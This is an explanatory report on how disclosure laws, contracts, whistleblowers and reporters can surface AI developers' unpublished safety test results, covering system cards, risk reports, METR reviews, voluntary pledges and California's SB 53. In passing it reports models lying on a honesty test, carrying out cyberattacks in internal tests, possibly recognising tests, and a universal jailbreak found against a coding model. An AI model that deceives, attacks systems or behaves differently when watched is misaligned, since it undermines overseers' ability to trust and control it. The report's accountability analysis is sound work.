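# How law and the press can bring AI developers' unpublished safety test results into the open

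## What safety test results are and who holds them

Companies that develop advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities and behaviour, usually before release. These tests, called safety evaluations, may check whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it acts against its instructions, or whether users can get round its safeguards. Many developers have also published a safety framework, a policy that states which risks the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a danger threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a framework. Its publisher, METR, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI companies' models as an outside evaluator.

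What the public learns from the tests depends first on the developer. Developers usually report results in a system card (Google and some others call it a model card), which describes a new model's abilities, limits and safety tests. They publish some results late or only in part, and never publish others. Outsiders who want the rest have to rely on disclosure statutes, public records requests, lawsuits, whistleblowers or reporters. Whether any of these works depends on which documents exist and who has a copy.

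### From transcript to system card

A safety evaluation first produces transcripts, which record the prompts, the model's replies, any reasoning it wrote before answering, and the tools it used. Human graders or software turn the transcripts into scores. Staff compare the scores with a threshold and write an internal risk assessment. Managers then decide whether to release the model, and someone writes the public document.

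Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a detailed example at more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same model. Fable has strict safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to vetted users. To test for biological and chemical weapons risks, Anthropic had experts develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading specialist). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, for which Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on a virology quiz with images, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. When asked to design DNA fragments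 that would evade screening at gene-synthesis companies, it met every criterion for one of ten pathogens.

Anthropic concluded from this that the model may significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, but that it cannot replace the scarce experts needed to make a novel one.

Even this much detail leaves a good deal out. The chemist's zero, for example, appears as a dot on a chart, which doesn't show whether the model refused, made mistakes or met an unusually demanding chemist. Anthropic warns that the automatic grading on the DNA test may reject workable designs and pass ones that would fail biologically. Someone with the transcripts could check both results.

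Scores also depend on how the test is set up. Anthropic had recently updated the software for the virology quiz. Its earlier model Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 under the old version, 0.59 to 0.56, but lower under the new one, 0.55 to 0.59. Anthropic regards these differences as meaningless. This is probably right, but it means that a score on this quiz alone cannot rank models this close together. Anthropic made the same point more generally in a research post in November 2026. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company acknowledged that results can change with the order of the answer options.

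Some tests are never written up. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed template for reporting evaluations, includes a question on this "file-drawer" risk, about whether the developer ran the test on earlier versions of the model and left those results out. The question matters because developers test many versions. Anthropic discloses that several of the biology scores in its card come from an earlier version with its safeguards removed.

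A developer's internal assessment is harder to see, but in one case the public and private versions can be compared. Besides system cards, Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports that cover all its models at once. In the public version of the August 2026 report, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic uses doubling as a marker for dangerous automation of research. It was less certain in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was just under two, and although it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but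 thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report did not learn of Anthropic's uncertainty until November, and then only because an outsider had seen both versions.

Developers can also withhold whole passages. Anthropic withheld an appendix from its first risk report, in February 2026, and the table of contents has "Appendix redacted" in place of its title.

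### Who holds a copy

The developer has the full record, including transcripts, scores, drafts, and the messages in which staff argued about them. Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations reported in its September card.

A contracted tester has the records of its own tests and whatever else the developer chose to show it, which can be a lot. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted version of the report along with other internal material. The contract decides what a tester may publish. Reuters, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, described the three tiers of access that Anthropic was setting up in October 2026. Testers in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Those in the upper two do not, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which the testers may dispute in public.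 METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report, is in the lowest, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its findings.

Government testers also hold results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Commerce Department's CAISI, test models by agreement with the developers. AISI released its first public overview in December 2025. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as an accessible summary of trends from two years of testing, which is much less detailed than the individual results.

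A regulator or state agency has whatever the law requires developers to send it, typically a report or summary. A court and the opposing side may have much rawer material, but only after someone has sued.

People tend to forget that employees also hold safety test results. When Anthropic redacted parts of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it let its technical staff in general read the full text. Some employees know the documents especially well because they led the writing. Zvi Mowshowitz relates in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches before he resigned in October 2026 and publicly criticised the company's safety culture.

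### Five legal positions

No single legal route covers all of these holders. The law can put an outsider, or the developer, in five quite different positions.

| Legal position | What it means | Whose copy it reaches | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | A developer must put a specified document on its website | The developer's | Everyone |
| Duty to file with an authority | A developer must send a specified document to a regulator or agency | The developer's | Officials |
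| Public right to request records | Anyone may ask a public body for a record, and the body must release it unless an exemption applies | Government testers, regulators and other public bodies | The requester, who may pass it on |
| Protected right to speak | An employer may not punish a worker for reporting wrongdoing or danger through the channels the law names | Employees' | Often an authority or a manager; the press only in some cases |
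| Power to demand documents | A court, prosecutor or legislative committee can order someone to hand over records | Any holder within its jurisdiction | Whoever made the demand; the public only if the records enter the open file |

Filing a document with a regulator does not make it public, though people often confuse the two. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, a developer sends its model report to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public does not get it. A company can meet a filing duty in full while its customers learn nothing, and a legislature may also exempt the filed document from public records requests.

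A duty to publish covers only the document the statute describes. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to "clearly and conspicuously publish" their safety frameworks. A framework explains how a company tests but contains no results, which the law deals with separately.

Of the positions in the table, only the power to compel documents regularly gives access to transcripts. An individual member of Congress can only request them. In August 2026 US Representative Greg Casar led a request to Anthropic for information about security incidents involving its models. According to a follow-up letter from his office, the company did not fully answer which period, models and types of evaluation its review of 141,006 test runs had covered, what prompts the models received, or what their reasoning traces contained. Anthropic was not legally required to answer, but a committee subpoena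 would have obliged it to produce the records or fight the order.

### The case for withholding and the case for publishing

Developers have four main reasons for keeping results back, and none of them is silly.

The most serious reason to withhold test results is the risk of misuse. If experts get a model to help them design a pathogen during a test, the transcript is close to a set of instructions, and nobody can recall it once it is public. This is a very good argument for withholding transcripts and protocols, but a much weaker one for withholding scores and verdicts, which Anthropic published for this kind of test.

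Trade secrecy can be defended on safety grounds, though it sounds like a weaker reason for withholding results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared with most of its most informative evidence redacted at the company's request. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might also give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was measuring. He has a point if the details really would speed up rivals, but the company with the commercial interest also decides which details those are, and outsiders cannot test its judgement without seeing them. Redaction on this scale is not inevitable.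 METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the text.

Security concerns mostly justify delaying the publication of safety test results, not withholding them permanently. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its filters against biological-weapons requests had not run on its contractor platforms for eleven months, during which roughly 50,000 people had access. Publishing this while the gap was open would have pointed attackers to it. Once the gap was closed, disclosure could help other developers look for the same fault, which Anthropic gave as one of its reasons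 for disclosing it.

Companies say less in public about legal exposure. A plaintiff could use a frank memo about a weak safeguard as evidence. If any doubt that staff record may end up in court, they will record fewer doubts and perhaps run fewer tests, which leaves less to disclose. It is not known how strong this effect is in practice, but it would be a stronger argument against forcing companies to disclose internal deliberations than against publishing the results themselves.

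The strongest argument for publication is that it lets outsiders check the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, made this argument in September 2026 in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that the science of whether humans could lose control of AI is so immature that auditors have no settled methods to apply. Accepting a bare verdict from a company or its evaluator therefore means trusting judgement that nobody has had the chance to assess. If the evidence is public, other scientists can form their own view, and a company gains less from hiring a friendly evaluator. Cotra also notes that rival companies mostly learn from what is public, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally awkward. The contractor platforms show why outside checking is needed. Anthropic's February report did not treat them as a source of risk,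 and its readers had no means of spotting the omission. In August the company revised its February rating from "very low" to "low".

Comparing developers requires more than their verdicts, because "below our threshold" means different things at different companies. OpenAI's "High" level for biology, as METR quotes it, concerns meaningful help to novices relative to the tools available in 2021. Microsoft uses a four-step scale to grade help to both experts and less skilled people. Developers also organize their documents differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 947 different section names across the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from the sharing platform Hugging Face, with the largest gaps in safety-critical categories. The format's age may be part of the cause, since the original model card template of 2019 has no dedicated place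 for safety evaluations, as *EvalCards* (2025) notes.

Finally, a business choosing a model can ask the vendor questions, but most people who would suffer from an engineered epidemic have no contract with the developer and no bargaining power. Their legislators can hardly judge whether voluntary testing is enough without knowing what the tests found. Publication may be the only way for the public and legislators to learn about the results.

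To judge a biological safety test, an outside reader needs the scores, the design of the test, who ran it and whether staff disagreed about the result. Hardly any of that would help someone make a weapon, so the case for publishing and the case for withholding conflict less than one might expect.

### An invented example

Before OpenAI released its model Astra, it promised further details of its safety tests "in the model's system card at launch", and it then published a system card. Fennick, an invented developer, makes a similar promise but does not keep it. Fennick has its headquarters in San Francisco, sells its models in the European Union, has shares on a US stock exchange, and is big enough to count as a large frontier developer under California's law.

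In spring 2026 Fennick tests whether its new model, Fennick 4, can help with biological weapons. Its own staff run a set of virology tasks, and the model scores above the company's danger threshold on two of them. A contracted laboratory convenes a panel of experts, who disagree. AISI runs its own tests under a voluntary agreement. An internal memo sets out the disagreement and recommends release with extra filters. Fennick releases the model in May and promises in a blog post that a full safety report is "forthcoming", but it has not published one by December.

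Fennick has all the records. The laboratory has its panel's transcripts, but its contract forbids it to publish without approval. AISI has its own results but has never seen the memo, which about a dozen employees have read. Regulators have whatever the law required Fennick to send them. No court has any records, because nobody has sued.

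## What developers promised to publish and what they did

Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, American developers published safety test results mainly because they had promised to. Fennick's blog post contains a small promise of this kind. The larger ones are in three agreements between companies and governments from 2023 and 2024, and in companies' own safety frameworks.

### What the companies signed

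In July 2023, Google and other leading AI companies met at the White House at the Biden administration's invitation and signed voluntary commitments. One was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" if the model was more powerful than the state of the art at the time. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), the companies agreed that each report should include "the safety evaluations conducted" and "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The companies agreed to include results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose".

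Google and others also accepted a G7 code of conduct in October 2023, which included a shorter promise to report publicly what their systems can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that more had joined by February 2025. The full text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has three passages on publication:

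- The companies will "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use".
- They will "provide public transparency" on how they assess and manage severe risks, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate".
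- They will explain how "if at all" outsiders, including governments and academics, take part in assessing the risks.

The White House text is more specific than the Seoul text because it names the kinds of result a report should contain. A company that signed only the Seoul text could describe a model's abilities and limits without giving a single test score. Both texts let the company decide what is too dangerous to publish. The Seoul text also lets it withhold commercially sensitive information, and does not require it to say when it has used either exception.

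Neither agreement sets a deadline for publishing a report on a model. The only deadline in the Seoul text is for the safety framework, which each company was to publish by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Nobody is responsible for checking whether the companies comply, and a company that doesn't faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. The Seoul signatories also reserved the right to change their approach, as long as they explained the change publicly.

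A year after the White House meeting, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that most companies were technically meeting most of their loosely worded commitments, often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta had promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, and they set up programmes to do so, but excluded jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Grant Fergusson of the advocacy group EPIC complained that even where companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders did not know what the companies had tested for or what the results were.

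### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute over a missing report began on March 25, 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google advertised the model as its most capable yet and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Those claims would put the model within the scope of the White House commitments.

On April 2 a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". Google had still not published the card when Nolan and Kahn's story came out on April 9. The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether Google had submitted the model to the UK's AISI or its US counterpart. Google had given AISI earlier generations of Gemini to test.

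Google published a model card in mid-April, more than three weeks after releasing the model. The card did not mention outside testing. A later update referred to "third-party external testers" but did not name them. In August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, that accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google told Time magazine that it had shared the model with AISI only after releasing it.

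On a literal reading, Google did not break its promises. It had promised to publish a report and to make the model's capabilities public, with no deadline for either, and it did both.

The public probably took Google's promise to report on each new model to mean that the report would come out at about the same time as the model, when users and governments need it. Google presumably knew this, and could have written a two-month delay into the commitment if it wanted one. But it is hard to hold Google to that understanding, because the commitment set no deadline and the company can always answer that the report is on its way.

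Google's position was weaker on the Seoul clause about outside involvement. The clause includes the words "if at all", so a company could comply by announcing that nobody outside had tested the model. Google did not give even that answer when reporters asked. A lawyer could still point out in Google's defence that this clause sets no deadline either.

Google said it ran the tests before the release. A card published on launch day shows that the company had results when it decided to launch, but when the card comes three weeks later, outsiders have only the company's word that it did. Some people who follow these reports closely would still prefer a deadline of about a month after release, because a launch-day deadline may lead companies to rush the tests. Either deadline would have settled the argument about Gemini in advance.

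Other developers behaved similarly. OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research weeks after releasing the system earlier in 2025, and critics found Meta's safety report on Llama 4 short and thin. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that lawmakers would have to write "clear transparency requirements that the companies can't shirk". By September 2025 the dispute had spread from publication dates to the meaning of "release". Hersey (2025) reported in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that civil society groups worried Google DeepMind was failing to meet its commitments by releasing models in a novel way. If a promise depends on a release, a company has some freedom to decide what counts as one.

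Fennick would benefit from every one of these gaps. Even if it had signed the Seoul text, it could say in December that the report it promised in May was still coming. It could also omit the two virology scores above its danger threshold from that report, on the ground that publishing them would increase risk, without saying it had done so.

### Disputes over companies' own rules

Safety frameworks are more precise than the government agreements, which makes breaches easier to spot. It has not made them easier to settle.

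xAI was late with the framework itself. It published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the findings of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. The fuller version came in August, six months after the Seoul deadline. It had an unusually clear rule: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models knowingly make false statements. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company explained that the model was for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher replies that a coding model which acts on its own is, if anything, more of a worry. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking came in at 49%.

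The exemption for coding models looks like an afterthought, and a score one point under the limit will arouse suspicion, though it proves nothing. But outsiders could object only because both the limit and the scores were public. A company with a vaguer framework, or one that had not disclosed the 71.9%, would have faced less criticism.

The 2026 dispute over Google's Deep Think was harder to judge because the key facts were not public. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer before answering. On February 12, Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", and a score more than twice as high seems to qualify.

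The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it. When asked again, Google added that it had run further tests and that they showed the model was safe to release. A week after launching the updated Deep Think, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had run on Gemini 3.1 Pro from the start, and that users therefore had access to an unannounced frontier model for a week while Google cited the evaluation of its predecessor.

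The inference is plausible, but the timing alone can't establish it. Google's two answers are also a little hard to reconcile. It is unclear why the company ran more evaluations if the old ones were enough, and if it did run more, it could have published them with the launch. The rule that Gallagher quotes is about carrying out evaluations, so Google may have fully complied with it without publishing anything new.

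OpenAI also faced a dispute that month, over the wording of its safety framework. It had classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Critics read the framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) for any model in that class. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It called the framework "ambiguous" and argued that the requirement applied only to models that can also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it admitted it had no robust way to test. Two prominent critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, thought the framework was clear. Gallagher notes that there is no independent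 body that could decide such a question before a model is released.

California now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and a broken public promise may also count as a deceptive statement to customers or investors. These rules let regulators or courts decide some of the same disputes.

### Scoring the companies

Individual cases tend to involve whichever company a reporter or campaigner was watching. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to be systematic. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%.

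The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%, close to the overall mean for all commitments. Most of the 11 probably do protect such valuable files but had published nothing that the researchers could give credit for.

Researchers who score companies on public evidence cannot tell whether a company has neglected a commitment or honoured it in private. They also have no way to know about a test if the company kept its bad result to itself. OpenAI's 83% therefore measures how much OpenAI disclosed, not how safe its models were. Wang and colleagues are open about the basis of their scores, and their main recommendation follows from it. They say a company that makes a public commitment should show how it is meeting that commitment, in a form that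 others can verify.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong measures against catastrophic AI risk, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

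The reviewers relied mostly on public material, supplemented by a survey. Five companies completed the survey. The four that did not were Alibaba and the three companies that failed. Not answering may have lowered their grades, or companies with little to show may have chosen not to answer. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers who release their models' weights for others to adapt, because the customer then adds the safety controls. The panel included several researchers known for their concern about advanced AI, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, so lenient grades were unlikely.

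The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier pledges to pause development if a model reached a specified danger threshold. They called this "moving the goalposts". This finding depends less on the reviewers' outlook than the others do, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies.

### Why pause pledges matter for disclosure

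A pledge to pause affects what a company is willing to find and report. Under Anthropic's original policy, a test result above certain thresholds could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors carried on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that policy, later said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

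If Karnofsky is right about the pressure, a company without a pause pledge has less reason to distort its results, and the public may get franker reports. But the company is then committed to doing less in response to those results. In 2024, a reader who learned that a model had crossed a threshold could look up what the developer had to do next, whereas by late 2026 they would often find that the developer intended to use its judgement.

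Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also undertook to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review from outside the company, a phrase Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Mowshowitz reasonably regards the policy as a plan more than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can change it at any time. Still, the resulting reports are the fullest voluntary disclosure any developer has made so far.

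### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its second periodic report on August 14, 2026, within its own six-month deadline. The public version, which is 186 pages long, disclosed two unreleased models more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic's staff were heavily using the stronger one, Model 2, for tasks such as writing software and generating training data. The White House commitment applies only to public releases, so it did not require Anthropic to disclose Model 2. This is a serious gap in the older promises, because a model can cause harm inside a company long before any customer uses it. Anthropic's models had carried out three cyberattacks during internal tests, and an unreleased model was responsible for one of them. Anthropic cited such incidents when it raised its rating of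 misalignment risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if something went wrong. A separate part lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Because the report sets out its reasoning, an outsider can dispute a specific step, which is hard to do when a developer publishes only a rating.

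Anthropic also changed some of its thresholds in the same document. It moved one of its biological weapons thresholds from models that significantly help attackers to models that functionally replace scarce human expertise, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Anyone comparing the company's verdicts before and after August has to allow for this change, though Anthropic did at least announce it.

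Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review the report. The review rated the report as mostly candid, but objected that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified and that Anthropic had left the most informative incident out of the public version. A developer's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, so its general praise deserves little weight. Its criticism is more interesting because Anthropic called it fair and printed it. Readers therefore know that an important incident is missing, but not what it was.

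### What METR saw and what it could say

The public did not get an assessment from outside the company until October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote it on behalf of METR, under the title *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their only evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the text, but made no redactions. METR made small changes to wording and method after feedback from the company, and states that none of its conclusions changed.

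METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophe as low. It agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. A low rating that depends on limited capabilities can also soon become outdated, since Anthropic's staff already work with a stronger model than the one it sells.

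The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who studied all 186 public pages would have formed too favourable an impression and could not have known it. METR's review helped by disclosing that the public evidence was too favourable, but readers still had to trust METR's reading of the examples.

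Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear intact, as it had done before. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. A veto is still a bad arrangement, even when the company doesn't use it, because if Anthropic had blocked a review, the public might never have learned that the review existed.

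Anthropic has since given up the veto for METR. On October 15, 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR would publish its results. METR's six-person team may see almost everything except user data, legal material and details of model architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic can still ask for redactions in categories fixed in advance. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that its research relies on free use of models provided by AI companies.

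Reviewers can get more access without the public learning more. METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which began before the new arrangement, drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on interviews with staff. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic's heavy redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which anyone forecasting the acceleration would need because bottlenecks could slow it. The October reviewers had read only a single document, but unlike the November reviewers, they could publish everything they wrote about it.

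METR had one useful protection in November, which was that it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul text calls for this much disclosure from a developer that withholds its own results.

### Promises in late 2026

Other developers have moved in the same direction, though not as far. Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's study in early 2026. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the July safety index. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that hardly any companies were interested in the survey when it began, but more than half now take part. OpenAI has announced that it too will let outside evaluators in.

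Signatories of a new agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Under the pledge as Anthropic describes it, a company could hire an evaluator and keep the findings private.

Developers still make promises without setting a date. On November 5, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR's assessment by promising the company's own analysis of how fast its AI was progressing and where it stood against its safety policy. ETV Bharat quoted his statement that the report would come "in the coming weeks".

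## California's duty to publish

Google could publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model because none of the agreements it had signed set a deadline. Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required developers of the largest models to publish a report on each new model by the day they release it. The biggest companies must also follow their own safety frameworks. The first prominent accusation under the law was that OpenAI had not followed its framework.

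### Who must publish, and when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

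Most of the duties fall only on companies that pass both thresholds. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, noted that outside analysts put only a few models above the computing threshold. Analysts have to estimate, because only the developer knows for certain how much computing power a training run used. The legislature seems to have seen this problem. Each year, starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions and consider whether outsiders could verify them.

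A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Giving it to an outside tester or using it inside the company does not count. The law therefore did not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report on Model 2, the stronger of the unreleased models in its August 2026 risk report, no matter how heavily its staff relied on it.

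The meaning of "substantially modified" is largely up to the developer, whose framework must describe how it decides. For example, if Google's Deep Think update only gave the old model more time for each answer, Google could probably argue that it didn't have to publish a new report. If Gallagher is right that the update ran on the unannounced Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google probably had to publish one on February 12, a week before it published the model card.

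### What the report must contain

Every frontier developer has to publish seven facts: its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these is a test result, and an ordinary product page would cover most of them.

A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took with that model to follow its framework. It can include these in a system card. Companies that already published system cards on launch day probably had little to change.

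The law requires companies to publish only "summaries" of their assessments, and it does not set a length or require scores or a description of how the tests worked. A California State Assembly committee analysis acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The duty also covers only assessments that a company carried out under its own framework, so a company with a narrow framework has less to report.

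OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for its coding model from February, shows how far a developer can go beyond the minimum. OpenAI reported that the model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and named the three it failed. The security company Irregular found that the model solved 86% of its network attack challenges but none in a harder set of multi-stage scenarios. The UK's AISI spent about ten hours attacking the safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single message that got round them across a range of harmful requests, though it needed repeated tries.

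OpenAI could probably have satisfied SB 53 with a single paragraph. The company would have had to disclose that it was treating the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity, that outside evaluators had taken part, and that it had applied the safeguards in its framework. Readers would not have learned from that paragraph that AISI got past the safeguards in about ten hours.

Fennick, the invented developer, broke the law on the day it released Fennick 4, because it promised a later report instead of publishing one. It should have summarised its virology test results and disclosed how far the contracted laboratory and AISI were involved. It would not have had to publish the scores, the expert panel's transcripts or the internal memo. But a summary that gave no hint of the two scores above Fennick's danger threshold would have risked breaking the law's ban on misleading statements.

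### Which tests the law covers

The summaries concern only catastrophic risk, and the definition is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
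- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is available elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

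The law's publication duty therefore does not cover most of the harms that people already complain about. A developer need not report whether its chatbot encourages self-harm, gives dangerous medical advice, leaks personal data or treats racial groups differently. These harms may have far more than 50 victims in total, but not in a single incident. The duty also does not cover tests of political persuasion, or tests of how much a model speeds up AI research unless the developer treats them as evidence about losing control. METR's disagreement with Anthropic was about this speedup in research.

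The law treats hacking more oddly. A model's expert help to someone making a weapon counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. A criminal who directs a model through each step of an attack is arguably supervising it. On that reading, a developer must summarise a test of whether its model can attack a power grid by itself, but not a test of how much the model would help a competent criminal do so. In practice the same tests often measure both, and OpenAI reports them together, but a developer that wanted to publish less could argue that the law allows it.

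### What only the state sees

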